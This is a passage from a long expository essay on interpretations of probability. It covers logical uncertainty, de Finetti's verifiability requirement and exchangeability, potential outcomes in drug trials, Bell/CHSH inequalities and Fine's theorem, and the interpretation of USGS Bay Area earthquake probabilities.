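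Physics needs uncertainty about logical facts too. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit deviates slightly from Newton's predictions. In November 1915 Einstein found that general relativity predicted exactly this deviation, and physicists counted it as strong support. But under Bayes' theorem, evidence that is already certain cannot raise a theory's probability. One solution is to say that Einstein learned that month that his theory implied the deviation, which a logically omniscient Einstein would already have known.

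One remedy, proposed by Ian Hacking in 1967, is to apply the rules only to possibilities the person hasn't ruled out. For the digit of π she has ten such possibilities, and she may assign 1/10 to each. Pettigrew has since developed the idea within the accuracy argument. Hacking's remedy leaves open how much a person should have ruled out. Someone who has accepted the axioms of arithmetic in a sense already has everything that follows from them, but working out the consequences takes time.

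Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described in 2016, accounts for the time it takes to find proofs. They imagine a market in tickets on mathematical sentences, with new prices every day, while a program gradually produces proofs. The traders are all the betting strategies that a computer can carry out reasonably fast. The market's prices count as good if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can set such prices.

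The original betting argument requires protection from a bookmaker who knows every logical truth, whereas these prices only have to withstand traders with limited computing power, and only over the long run. A theorem's price can start well below 1 but approaches 1 over time, as the prices converge to values that obey the rules of probability. For a series of digits of π too remote to compute in the time available, the price of "it is a 7" approaches 0.10, provided that no fast trader can find a pattern in the digits.

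The algorithm is far too slow for practical use. Its guarantee would still hold if the prices were changed on any finite number of days, so it can't show that 0.9 was a better price than 0.5 for the Riemann hypothesis in 2025. To show that, one would have to score a mathematician's credences on many conjectures when they are proved or disproved, the way people score weather forecasters.

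## The instrumentalist view: probabilities only for what can be checked

De Finetti thought that a claim has a probability only if somebody could check it and so settle a bet on it. Somebody could settle a bet on a remote digit of π by computing the digit, but nobody could ever settle a bet about Eudoxus's feet. On de Finetti's view, a number attached to a claim about those feet isn't a probability, however sincerely somebody holds it.

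De Finetti is more famous for a broader claim, "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST", which he made in the preface to the 1974 edition of his *Theory of Probability*. Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)* reprints part of the preface with comments. He compared belief in objective probabilities to belief in phlogiston, the ether, and fairies and witches. For him, a probability was a person's uncertainty expressed as a number, not a property of the coin or the weather. The uncertainty could be about the future, a badly remembered past, or a calculation the person couldn't be bothered to do, so he allowed probabilities for digits of π. Many Bayesians would agree with all of this, but far fewer accept his further demand that somebody must be able to check the claim.

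### Bets that never settle

The argument for that demand runs as follows.

1. A probability is a tool for managing uncertainty, and a person's credence in a claim shows itself in the bets she would accept on it.
2. A bet needs a settlement, so both sides must agree on what would count as winning.
3. A claim that nobody can verify never settles, so no bet on it ever costs anyone anything.
4. Credences are coherent if they don't expose their holder to a sure loss, and only coherent credences are probabilities.
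5. Where no loss is possible, nothing separates coherent credences from incoherent ones, so an unverifiable claim has no probability.

Step 2 excludes vague claims as well as lost facts. Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2014) point out in *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event* that de Finetti reserved the word "event" for questions where people had fixed in advance what would settle them. "The country will be in decline by 2050" is not an event in this sense until someone defines decline.

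They also work out the price of a bet that can't be settled. Their example compares a bet that it will rain tomorrow in Russell Square, London, with a bet that a particular number of raindrops fell there last winter. The ordinary rules of probability allow a price of 0.50 for each. But anyone who pays 0.50 for the raindrop ticket will lose the money, because nobody will ever count those drops, so the only safe price is 0. The same is true of a ticket on the denial. A claim and its denial therefore both get 0, although their ordinary probabilities must add up to 1. The price of 0 means that the ticket is worthless and doesn't imply that the claim is false.

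Observation can settle some questions in only one direction. Anyone watching a computer program will see it stop if it eventually does, but if it runs forever, they may never be able to tell. Flaminio and colleagues find that "this program will stop" is neither an event in de Finetti's sense nor completely beyond checking, and their theory assigns it no betting price.

Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues that de Finetti limited probabilities to what can be checked because of what he thought probabilities were for, not because he adopted the verification criterion of logical positivism, which was at its height when he wrote. On this reading, "Eudoxus had bigger feet" is meaningful, and a person may expect it to be true to some degree, but her expectation isn't a probability because it can't serve the purpose of one.

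Berkovitz also denies that de Finetti defined probability as betting behaviour, as many textbooks suppose. Bets were his way of measuring credences that people already had, and he came to think it a poor one, because a bettor facing a shrewd bookmaker has reasons to misstate her credences. He later preferred a penalty based on the Brier score. Berkovitz writes it in a form that makes the demand for verifiability explicit:

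Loss = sum over all events of H × ((E − d) / k)²

Here d is the stated credence, E is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and k sets how much the event matters. H is 1 if the event is verifiable and 0 if it isn't. For the claim about Eudoxus's feet, H is 0, so a person can state a credence of 0.9 in both the claim and its denial without penalty. The buyer in the raindrop example lost her stake, whereas nobody loses anything here, but the ordinary rules of probability don't constrain credences in either case.

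The person who is 90% sure of both seems to be making a mistake. Ramsey would have said that she contradicts herself, and that a sure loss would only make the contradiction easier to see. If he was right, the rules apply to Eudoxus's feet as much as to tomorrow's rain, and step 5 fails. De Finetti may have had some sympathy with this view, since one of his translators reported that he accepted "consistent" as a translation of his word for "coherent". Berkovitz replies that reading coherence as consistency can't explain why de Finetti confined probabilities to verifiable events. That is a good argument about what de Finetti meant, but it doesn't show that he was right.

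### Seven heads in ten tosses

Statisticians routinely assign probabilities to parameters, such as a coin's bias, and make good predictions with them. The demand that probabilities be given only to what can be checked seems to rule this out. No finite number of tosses reveals a coin's bias exactly, so a bet that the bias lies between 0.6 and 0.7 never strictly settles. De Finetti's representation theorem explains how statisticians can use such probabilities without believing that biases exist.

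The theorem starts from exchangeability, which Dawid used for students and exams. A person who treats a series of tosses as exchangeable is as confident of heads-heads-tails as of tails-heads-heads. Suppose she would say this of the series however far it went on. De Finetti proved that her credences must then fit the following formula, in which k is the number of heads in n tosses:

P(a particular sequence) = ∫₀¹ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(θ)

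The expression θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the probability of the sequence if the tosses are independent and the coin has bias θ. The integral averages this over all possible biases, with weights F that behave exactly like a prior. So anyone whose probabilities don't depend on the order of the tosses reasons as if she had a prior over the coin's unknown bias, even if she has never thought about a bias. The left side of the formula concerns only the tosses, which anyone can observe.

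Suppose F gives every bias equal weight, and ten tosses produce seven heads. Her credence in that exact sequence is the average of θ⁷(1 − θ)³ over all biases, which is 1/1320. Her credence in the same sequence followed by another head is the average of θ⁸(1 − θ)³, which is 1/1980. Dividing the second credence by the first gives her credence in heads on the next toss, which is 1320/1980, or 8/12. In general, this credence is (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n tosses.

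The coin's bias does not appear in the answer, and it can be left out of the calculation too. Suppose a box holds one card marked "heads" and one marked "tails". Before each toss, the probability of heads is the share of heads cards in the box, and after each toss a card matching the result is added. After seven heads and three tails, 8 of the 12 cards are heads cards, so the probability of heads on the next toss is 8/12. This procedure always gives the same probabilities as the equal-weights prior, although it involves no unknown quantity. The prior can also be stated in observable terms, because weighting all biases equally amounts to giving each possible number of heads in ten tosses, from 0 to 10, the same probability of 1/11. *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* (Dawid, 2004) credits this idea to Thomas Bayes, who justified his uniform prior by a judgement about the number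 of successes.

The theorem requires her to be willing to extend the series indefinitely. Suppose instead that the series ends after two deals, from a shuffled pair of one red card and one black card. Red-black and black-red are equally likely, so the deals are exchangeable, but no mixture of biases fits them. Any mixture that makes red and black equally likely gives two reds a probability of at least 1/4, and here two reds are impossible.

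This account works well for parameters. If a frequentist asks what it could mean for a fixed bias to have a probability, the instrumentalist can answer that it is shorthand for probabilities of tosses. The theorem also explains why the frequentist's observed frequencies count as evidence. After enough tosses, someone with exchangeable credences will expect future frequencies close to those she has seen, unless her prior excluded them. *On De Finetti's Philosophy of Probability* (Elliot, 2019) explains that de Finetti valued frequencies as data that people can verify, although he denied that probability consists of them.

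The shorthand also avoids a puzzle about physical chances. Suppose half of a mint's coins have a bias of 0.4 towards heads and the other half have a bias of 0.6. Heads comes up in 60% of all the tosses of a 0.6 coin, but in only 50% of the first tosses of all the mint's coins. The first toss of a 0.6 coin belongs to both groups, so Dawid asks which figure is its physical propensity to land heads, and notes that no instrument could settle the question. De Finetti doesn't have to choose, because he treats both figures as steps in organising one person's expectations about tosses.

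### When the order matters after all

The theorem describes what a person with exchangeable credences is committed to believing. Dawid stresses that she must be certain that the frequency of heads will settle down, but she may be wrong.

Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, give an example that shows how badly a forecaster can do by assuming that cases are exchangeable. Suppose that probation officers become stricter after citing an offender for breaking the rules, so that the next case ends in a citation 50% of the time, compared with 10% after a case without one. In the long run, about 17% of cases end in citations, and a forecaster who treats the cases as exchangeable will settle on a forecast of about 17% for every case. More cases won't help her, because updating by Bayes' theorem can't reveal that order matters if her prior gave that possibility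 no weight.

De Finetti answered that people can change their minds as well as update. "There is nothing of which one cannot repent!" he told his students. She could drop her original judgement and treat the cases that follow a citation and the other cases as two separate exchangeable groups. This seems sensible, but she can't tell from the rules of coherence when to do it, since her old credences were as coherent as the new ones will be.

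She could find this out with Dawid's check of calibration within a chosen set of cases. Among the cases that follow a citation, her average forecast is 17%, but 50% end in another citation. Dawid turns this kind of check into a general account of how probabilities connect with the world. He argues that probability is a purely theoretical term with no direct physical counterpart, and that a model connects with the world only through events to which it gives a probability of 1. If such an event is named in advance and doesn't happen, the model is refuted. Dawid calls the event a Borel criterion, after the French mathematician Émile Borel.

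If a coin is fair and its tosses are independent, 1,000 tosses will almost certainly include between 430 and 570 heads, so a count of 620 would be a good reason to drop that model. The critic has to name the event beforehand, because every exact sequence of 1,000 tosses is extremely improbable, and one of them is bound to occur. The test can also be a bet. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets at the odds the model implies, never risking more than he has. If his fortune grows without limit, he has discredited the model.

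This goes further than de Finetti would. He held that no result can refute a probabilistic theory, since every possible result remains possible, though people may have practical reasons to replace one theory with another. Dawid admits that his version has problems. Strictly, checking an event with probability exactly 1, such as the share of heads approaching one half, takes infinitely many tosses. Some pairs of models also can't be separated by any Borel criterion. For example, one model might give heads a probability of 0.5 on every toss, and another 0.9 on the first toss, 0.7 on the second, 0.63 on the third and so on, reaching 0.504 by the hundredth. Dawid replies that after enough tosses the two models make nearly the same predictions, so it doesn't matter which one we use, but it does matter to somebody who has to bet on the first toss.

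### False assumptions and useful ones

Berk and Freedman use the officers to show that the usual standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) can be too small. The usual formula, which assumes that the cases are independent, gives a standard error of 3.8 percentage points for 17 citations in 100 cases. Their simulation of the process showed that the correct figure was 5.8. In a variant in which the officer judges each case by one of the previous four, it was 6.2, and the dependence between neighbouring cases was so weak that a researcher would probably miss it.

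So a probability calculation depends on claims about how officers behave, even if its author hasn't considered them. Berk and Freedman apply this to a case of apparent discrimination. Of 1,084 offenders under supervision, 34% are black, but of the 119 whom officers cited, 45% are black. A standard test says that a gap this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The test assumes that the 119 names were drawn at random, which is not how officers choose whom to cite. If dependence made the standard error 50% larger, as it did in the simulation, the figure would be about 5%.

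Researchers often defend such calculations by treating their data as a random sample from an imaginary population of all the cases that the same social process could have produced. Berk and Freedman answer that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary". They don't share de Finetti's view of probability, since they accept probabilities that come from real random sampling. But they similarly require that somebody be able to observe whatever the number depends on.

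Spiegelhalter is more relaxed about false assumptions. In his essay in Scientific American, he returns to the dexamethasone trial, whose analysts calculated that a difference as large as theirs had a probability of 0.01% if the drug did nothing. Their model falsely assumed that patients were independent and that everyone in a group had the same probability of surviving for 28 days. He thinks the conclusion was safe anyway, because the effect was so strong that a more realistic model would have changed little, though he would want to test the assumptions if the result had been marginal. This is compatible with Berk and Freedman's view, since they object mainly to people who never ask whether the assumptions matter.

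Spiegelhalter allows that it may be reasonable to speak of "the" probability for roulette wheels, shuffled cards, large collections of gas molecules and the inheritance of genes, and he leaves quantum events aside. He regards all other probabilities as judgements, not estimates of a true value. He cites de Finetti's theorem to argue that this doesn't matter in practice, because anyone who judges a series to be exchangeable should act as if objective chances were driving it. He concludes that probability probably doesn't exist, but that "it is often useful to act as if it did".

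Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST"*, objects that this turns probability into a convenient fiction. He argues that for de Finetti it was the logic of coherent belief, which nobody may set aside just because it is no longer convenient. Part of this disagreement goes away if we separate the coin's chance from the rules for combining credences. De Finetti was happy to treat the chance as a fiction, since the theorem lets people act as if the coin had one. Spiegelhalter, like Costa, doesn't treat the rules as a fiction, and he notes that Ramsey derived them from preferences among gambles. The remaining question is why anyone must obey the rules, and de Finetti appeals to logic on Costa's reading and to usefulness on Berkovitz's.

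### Is the demand too strict?

Most Bayesians who admire de Finetti ignore his demand for verifiability, partly because it conflicts with ordinary statistical reasoning. De Finetti understood the probability of E given H as the price of a bet on E that is called off if H is false. If nobody can ever verify H, nobody knows whether to call off the bet. Nobody can verify that a die is exactly fair, yet any statistician will say that the probability of two sixes in two throws, given that the die is fair, is 1/36. Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, calls the verifiability requirement "unnecessarily restrictive for our purposes". Following Ramsey, he proposes that we suppose the die is fair and ask how confident we would then be of two sixes, which gives 1/36 even if no perfectly fair die has ever existed.

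Dethier (2023), in *Supposition and (Statistical) Models*, replies that Sprenger confuses two kinds of supposing. A standard example of the difference is that if Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did, but it doesn't follow that if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have. This objection is a problem for Sprenger's explanation of why credences should match the model, but it doesn't support the idea that we can suppose only what we could verify.

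A more practical complaint is that people act on scientific theories although bets on theories never settle. De Finetti has a decent answer. Suppose an astronomer is 70% confident in one theory and 30% confident in its only rival, and the theories give tomorrow's observation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. Her probability for the observation is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, and a bet on that will settle tomorrow. The 70% has the same role as the weights on the coin's biases, and an instrumentalist can accept it as a step in calculating the 0.69.

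This doesn't work when the decision depends on the unverifiable claim itself. Suppose a judge must decide whether a man who died thirty years ago signed his will under threat. The witnesses are dead too, and no future observation will settle it. Whether the judge upholds the will should depend on how probable the threat was, and it is useless to tell the judge that there is no such probability. The judge's credence guides the decision, so by de Finetti's own standard of usefulness it looks like a probability.

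What people can verify also changes. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. Within twenty-five years, Gustav Kirchhoff had identified sodium in the sun from its light. On a strict reading, "the sun contains sodium" had no probability in 1835 and acquired one when the instruments improved, although the sun had stayed the same. A claim can also lose its probability, as when a fire destroys the only records that could verify it. Flaminio and colleagues accept this consequence, since they define an event relative to what the bettors know and could come to know. Dawid allows for it by separating claims that are untestable at present from claims that no extension of our theories or instruments could ever test, though he concedes that the boundary isn't always clear.

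De Finetti called verifiability "often vague and illusive" and declined to define it. Berkovitz thinks he was willing to count highly idealised kinds of checking. That would allow the judge's probability, because a bystander could have seen the signing. It would also allow probabilities for the size of Eudoxus's feet, which a contemporary could have measured with a ruler, and for last winter's raindrops. A requirement this loose would exclude very little that a Bayesian would want to keep, but it would still exclude the correlation between the temperatures in Greenwich and New York at one particular noon, which no bystander could have measured.

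## Quantities that can never be observed together

A doctor can observe whether a patient recovers with a drug or whether she recovers without it, but no one can ever observe both. Similarly, physicists can test a photon, a particle of light, with a filter at one angle or at another, but they can't get both results from the same photon. Many different joint probabilities for the patient's two outcomes fit all the data, but for some sets of measurements on light, no joint probabilities for the results do.

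### One patient, with and without the drug

In a very large trial, a computer picks half the patients at random to receive a drug. Of these, 50% recover, compared with 30% of the others. Many statisticians describe each patient by two potential outcomes, one with the drug and one without it. Neyman introduced the idea, and Donald Rubin revived it in the 1970s. On this description, there are four kinds of patient: those who would recover either way, those who would recover only with the drug, those who would recover only without it, and those who wouldn't recover either way.

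The 50% of patients who recover with the drug are those who would recover either way plus those it helps. The 30% who would recover without it are those who would recover either way plus those it harms. The share helped is therefore 20 points larger than the share harmed. The drug helps at least 20% of patients, because the share harmed can't be negative, and at most 50%, because everyone it helps recovers with it. Every value in that range is possible.

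| Kind of patient | Least help | Independent outcomes | Most help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| Recovers only with the drug | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Recovers only without it | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Recovers neither way | 50% | 35% | 20% |

All three columns would produce the same trial results. The middle one assumes a patient's two outcomes are independent, so the share helped is 50% × 70%. In general, if the recovery rates are p with the drug and q without it, the share helped is at least p − q (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and 1 − q.

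This is a case of partial identification, in which even unlimited data of the available kind can only narrow a quantity to a range, not a single value. A bigger trial makes the ends of the range more exact but leaves them 30 percentage points apart. The typical error in the 50%, for example, is 5 points with 100 patients in each group and half a point with 10,000. A confidence interval, by contrast, shrinks towards a single value as the data accumulate.

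*Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) shows that the range from such a trial narrows to a single value only if the result of one of the treatments is certain. For example, if nobody recovers without the drug, then everyone who recovers with it recovers because of it.

Other information can narrow the range. Suppose half the patients carry a gene, and 90% of carriers recover with the drug and 20% without it. For everyone else, the rates are 10% and 40%. The overall rates are still 50% and 30%, but the drug helps between 70% and 80% of carriers and between 0% and 10% of the others, which averages out at 35% to 45%. Being able to test for the gene is more useful to a doctor than the narrower range, because she can give the drug only to carriers, and 65% of her patients will then recover.

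People's own choices can provide the same kind of information. Dawid and Senn analyse an invented example from Scott Mueller and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which 49% of men recover with a drug in a trial and 21% without it. On these figures alone, the drug helps between 28% and 49% of men. Outside the trial, where men choose for themselves, 49% of all men take the drug and recover, 21% take it and don't recover, 21% refuse it and recover, and 9% refuse it and don't recover.

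When the trial gives men the drug regardless of their wishes, 49% recover. The men who want the drug account for all of these recoveries, so a man who would refuse it never recovers if he has to take it. By the same reasoning, a man who wants the drug never recovers without it. The drug therefore helps exactly 49% of men and harms exactly 21%. This holds only if the men in the trial have the same wishes and prospects as the men outside it, which Dawid and Senn consider highly implausible. Other figures for what men choose may narrow the range of possible percentages only a little.

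They also doubt that doctors need to know the answer. A doctor who thinks harming a patient is three times as bad as failing to help one would withhold the drug, since 49 is less than 3 × 21. Only 21% of the men would then recover instead of 49%, and Dawid and Senn find it hard to call that ethical. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, similarly conclude that when the outcome is death, rules based on the pair of outcomes will in general lead to more deaths. A defender of such rules could answer that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. For these men, though, asking each one what he wants would be better, because 70% recover when they choose for themselves.

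### Is there a fact about the other outcome?

Dawid has a more basic objection. He can measure how long his headache lasts if he takes aspirin, or how long it lasts if he doesn't, but no conceivable measurement could give the difference. Models can therefore match on everything observable and still differ on what aspirin did for him, as the columns of the table differ on the drug. Dawid calls much of the work on potential outcomes "fundamentally metaphysical". He and Senn add that the pair of potential outcomes makes sense only if the present state of the world already determines what would happen under each treatment, and perhaps not even then.

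Pearl's *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference* (2000), a reply to an earlier paper by Dawid, accepts the determinism but denies that it makes patients' fates mysterious. A patient's outcome depends on the treatment and on everything else that might affect her, including what happens after the treatment. Once all of that is fixed, she must be one of the four kinds of patient. Since nobody knows all of it, each kind has a probability, and so does the pair of outcomes. Pearl says that only quantum phenomena might conflict with this account.

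Pearl also argues that people need the pair of outcomes to answer an ordinary question: "My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?" In the trial where 50% recovered with the drug and 30% without it, the drug caused between 20 and 50 of every 50 recoveries among treated patients, so the probability that it caused any one of them is between 40% and 100%. If the drug never harms anyone, the probability is exactly 40%. Pearl points out that data can refute the assumption of no harm, and the figures for the men would do so.

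He thinks people can test such claims by seeing whether aspirin helps the same person with later headaches. This test requires the person to respond the same way each time, and nobody can repeat it on a patient who has died. Dawid and Senn describe a study in which volunteers took two versions of a drug twice each, to compare how much of it their bodies absorbed. The average over all the volunteers was a better guide to each person than that person's own results.

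Dawid seems right that a doctor choosing a treatment needs only the two recovery rates. But a court deciding whether a drug caused an injury has to ask what would have happened without it, even if the evidence supports only a range of probabilities. Both sides can accept the bounds. The claim that the drug helps 35% of patients goes beyond the data but doesn't contradict them or the rules of probability.

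### Four measurements, two at a time

A laser can produce pairs of entangled photons, whose polarisations (the directions in which the light vibrates) quantum theory describes only jointly. Two distant experimenters, Alice and Bob, each receive one photon from every pair and test it with a filter, recording +1 or −1. Alice sets her filter at 45° (result A) or 0° (result A′), and Bob sets his at 22.5° (result B) or 67.5° (result B′). From one pair of photons they can learn A and B, for example, but never A and A′.

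After many pairs, they calculate a correlation for each combination of settings, which is the average product of their two results. It is +1 if the results always agree, −1 if they always disagree, and 0 if they agree half the time. They then combine the four correlations:

S = E(AB) + E(AB′) + E(A′B) − E(A′B′)

Suppose every pair of photons has a value for all four results, whichever two Alice and Bob measure. For one pair, the corresponding sum is

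AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

If B and B′ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is +2 or −2. If they are opposite, the first bracket is 0 and the second is +2 or −2. The sum is therefore always +2 or −2. If the four results have a joint distribution, meaning a probability for every combination of their values, S is the average of this sum and must lie between −2 and 2. This is the CHSH inequality, which John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published in 1969, building on a theorem of the physicist John Bell.

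Quantum theory predicts a value of about 2.83 for the filter angles used here, as *Tackling Loopholes in Experimental Tests of Bell's Inequality* (2020) reports. In three of the four combinations, the filters are 22.5° apart and the results should agree 85% of the time. In the fourth, A′ and B′, the filters are 67.5° apart and the results should disagree 85% of the time.

You can see what is wrong without the formula. If A′ agrees with B, B agrees with A, and A agrees with B′, then A′ must agree with B′. Each of the first three agreements fails about 15% of the time, so A′ and B′ could disagree at most about 45% of the time, but quantum theory predicts that they disagree 85% of the time.

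In 1980 Boris Tsirelson proved that in quantum theory S cannot exceed 2√2, about 2.83. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) gives a short proof. The order of two measurements on the same photon can matter. The square of the quantity whose average is S equals 4 minus a product of two terms, one measuring how much the order matters for Alice and the other for Bob. Neither term can exceed 2 in size, so the square is at most 8 and S is at most 2√2. If the order makes no difference for at least one of them, the product is zero and the limit is 2 again, which *A formalization of the CHSH inequality and Tsirelson's upper-bound in Isabelle/HOL* (2023) confirms with a computer-checked proof. S can therefore exceed 2 only if Alice and Bob each choose between measurements that can't be made together.

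Experiments agree with quantum theory. *Approaching Tsirelson's bound in a photon pair experiment* (2015) reports an S of 2.82759, with an error of about 0.0005, against a theoretical limit of 2.82843. *Violation of Bell Inequality with Time-Energy Entangled Photons* (2026) reports an S 4.3 standard deviations above 2, measured over a 10.2 km open-air link.

In early experiments, detectors missed many photons, and those they caught might have been unrepresentative. A signal might also have had time to pass between the two sides. According to *The road of quantum entanglement* (2026), several experiments in 2015 ruled out both problems at once. On 30 November 2016, about 100,000 volunteers supplied the choices of settings for 13 more experiments, in case machines' random choices were somehow connected with the particles.

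### Fine's theorem

If a joint distribution exists, the CHSH inequality requires S to lie between −2 and 2. The minus sign in S can go on any of the four correlations, and the same bounds apply to each version, which gives eight inequalities. In 1982 the philosopher Arthur Fine proved the converse, that if all eight hold, some joint distribution of the four results matches everything Alice and Bob observe.

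*Two Proofs of Fine's Theorem* (Halliwell, 2014) treats this as a problem of filling in missing numbers. Four results with two values each have 16 combinations, and because their probabilities add up to 1, 15 numbers specify them all. The data supply eight of these numbers, which are the average of each result and the four correlations. The other seven, such as the correlation between A and A′, are free. If the inequalities hold, the seven can be chosen so that all 16 probabilities are zero or above. When S is 2.83, every choice makes at least one of the 16 negative, so they can't be valid probabilities.

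*Classical versus quantum probability* (2018) points out that the theorem also requires that the probability of each experimenter's results doesn't depend on what the other experimenter measures. Quantum theory meets this condition, since Alice gets +1 equally often whichever angle Bob chooses.

The drug trial gives only two recovery rates and does not measure how the two outcomes are correlated. Any two rates fit some joint distribution, because one can always treat the outcomes as independent. Alice and Bob, by contrast, observe four of the six possible pairings of their results, and the correlations in those four are enough to rule out every joint distribution.

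The measurements don't contradict each other, because each correlation comes from a different group of photon pairs. Berkovitz (2012), in *The World According to de Finetti*, quotes the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky's point that frequencies can violate a limit like the CHSH inequality only if they are counted in separate samples.

### Giving up the values or giving up locality

One response is the title of a 1978 paper by the physicist Asher Peres, *Unperformed experiments have no results*. On this view, if Alice sets her filter at 45°, there is no fact about what she would have found at 0°. The sum of four products then has no value for any pair of photons, so the limit can't be derived. Dawid says much the same about the headache he didn't treat, but there the view is optional, since potential outcomes fit all the data. Peres's view also doesn't explain why distant results agree so often.

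De Finetti's requirement that events be checkable leads to a similar conclusion. By the ordinary rules of probability, someone who is 90% confident that A is +1 and 90% confident that A′ is +1 must be at least 80% confident that both are. Berkovitz argues that this constraint doesn't apply on de Finetti's view, because nobody could check both. To exploit someone whose beliefs match quantum theory, a bookmaker would need bets on all four combinations of settings for the same photons, but he would have to call off three of them. A person can therefore have a separate probability function for each combination, with no larger function that contains them all.

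Followers of this view can't assume that every measurement has a predetermined result. In 1967 Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker found 117 directions for measuring the spin of a certain kind of particle. They proved that the particle can't have a definite value for all of them if each value must be the same whatever else is measured with it. Berkovitz accepts that this result limits the advantage of de Finetti's approach.

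Other Bayesians reinterpret quantum probabilities more broadly. Fuchs and Stacey (2019) describe QBism, the view that these probabilities are a person's degrees of belief about the consequences of her own actions. Alice can have beliefs about each measurement she might make, but no action of hers would produce all four results.

Hidden values are still possible if distant events can influence each other. In Bohmian mechanics, particles always have definite positions, and measuring one particle can immediately change how its distant partner will respond. The original positions have an ordinary joint distribution, but it isn't a joint distribution of the four results, because Bob's result can depend on which measurement Alice has made. Other theories avoid such influences by letting the particles' hidden state depend on the measurement settings, either through effects that travel backwards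 in time or through a common cause of the state and the settings. The common-cause version is called superdeterminism, and *Addressing Local Realism through Bell Tests at Colliders* (2025) notes that no experiment can exclude it.

The problem with a claim such as "all four results would have been +1 for 10% of the photon pairs" is that no ordinary probability function matches the four observed correlations. Replacing the 10% with a range wouldn't help, because any other percentage would have the same fault. In "the drug helps 35% of patients", by contrast, the 35% is one of many values that an ordinary probability function could assign, and the trial can't show which is correct. Keeping the photon claim requires accepting that distant measurements influence each other or that the photons' hidden state depends on the measurement settings.

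## Numbers produced by a model: earthquakes and climate

Unlike a patient's two potential outcomes, an earthquake is easy to observe. In October 1999 the US Geological Survey (USGS) announced a probability of 0.70 ± 0.1 that at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more would strike the San Francisco Bay region before 2030. By then we will know whether one did. Yet David Freedman and Philip Stark argue in *What is the Chance of an Earthquake?* (2009) that no standard interpretation of probability applies to this number, and they call both the 0.70 and the ± 0.1 shaky.

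### What the 0.70 and the ±0.1 could mean

USGS (1999) describes how dozens of scientists arrived at the figure. They divided seven fault systems into nineteen segments and estimated how often each would rupture, alone or with its neighbours. They also required the total movement to match the 36 to 43 millimetres a year by which the Pacific and North American plates slide past each other. Then they converted these long-term rates into 30-year probabilities with three models. The simplest, the Poisson model, assumes that earthquakes occur at random at a steady average rate. The other two assume that strain builds up on a fault after each earthquake, so the next one becomes more likely over time. Where the scientists disagreed about a model, they kept the alternatives and weighted them by expert opinion.

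In a much simplified example, one model gives a probability of 0.9 and another gives 0.5. Experts who trust both equally would average these to 0.7, and could report 0.7 ± 0.2 because each model differs from the average by 0.2. The Survey's ±0.1 similarly reflects differences between models and uncertainty in the measurements.

Counting equally possible cases doesn't help interpret the 0.70, because the Earth has no symmetry like that of a die. Treating "earthquake" and "no earthquake" as equally possible would give a probability of 0.5 for any magnitude in any region.

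A frequentist probability requires repetitions of the years 2000 to 2030, which will happen only once. We could use earlier 30-year periods instead, but the frequency depends on where we start counting. Major earthquakes struck the region in 1838, 1868, 1906 and 1989, so four of the six periods from 1820 to 1999 contained one. Counting from 1836 gives three of the five periods completed by 1999. The periods also aren't alike, since the Survey's scientists think the great earthquake of 1906 reduced activity for much of the twentieth century.

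Freedman and Stark's claim seems too strong if probability means degree of belief. The Survey defined the event by magnitude, area and date, so a person can be 70% confident that it will happen and can bet on it, because the outcome will be known. The 0.70 combines many scientists' opinions and may match nobody's, so it is less clear whose belief it is. Still, anyone can adopt it, as people adopt a weather forecast.

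The ±0.1 is harder to interpret. It could be how far 0.70 might be from the true probability, but then the earthquake must have a chance or frequency of its own, which the belief view was meant to avoid assuming. It can't be a margin around the outcome, which will be 0 or 1. It also makes no difference to someone pricing a single bet, who should pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if the earthquake happens, with or without the ±0.1.

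### The forecast after 27 years

The official probability of a large earthquake in the San Francisco Bay region has stayed in a fairly narrow range. A working group gave 67% in 1990. The figure was 70% in 1999, and USGS then lowered it to 62% for 2003 to 2032. *2008 Bay Area Earthquake Probabilities* (2008) gives 63%, and USGS's *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (2016) gives 72%. Quarnstrom (2026), in *A Bay Area Earthquake Drought Has Increased the Probability of a Quake*, reports the newest figure, 74.1% for the next 30 years, from an update that the San Francisco Chronicle requested.

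All of these lie within 0.1 of 0.70. The estimate may be sound, or each group may have hesitated to depart far from the previous estimate. Stark notes that this second effect, called anchoring, can mislead whole disciplines, as when Robert Millikan's first value for the electron's charge was too low and later measurements rose only slowly from it.

According to ABC News' *Odds of major earthquake striking San Francisco Bay Area* (2026), the latest rise in the probability is due to more time having passed without a major earthquake, which lets stress build up. In a Poisson model with a known rate, a quiet decade doesn't change the probability. If the rate is uncertain, a quiet decade should lower the estimate, as a run of tails lowers one's estimate of a coin's bias towards heads. So the same lack of earthquakes can raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the model.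 A rising probability also doesn't mean that scientists think earthquakes are more frequent. According to the California Department of Conservation's *UCERF3*, the model behind the 72% figure lowered the estimated statewide rate of earthquakes around magnitude 6.7 by about 30%.

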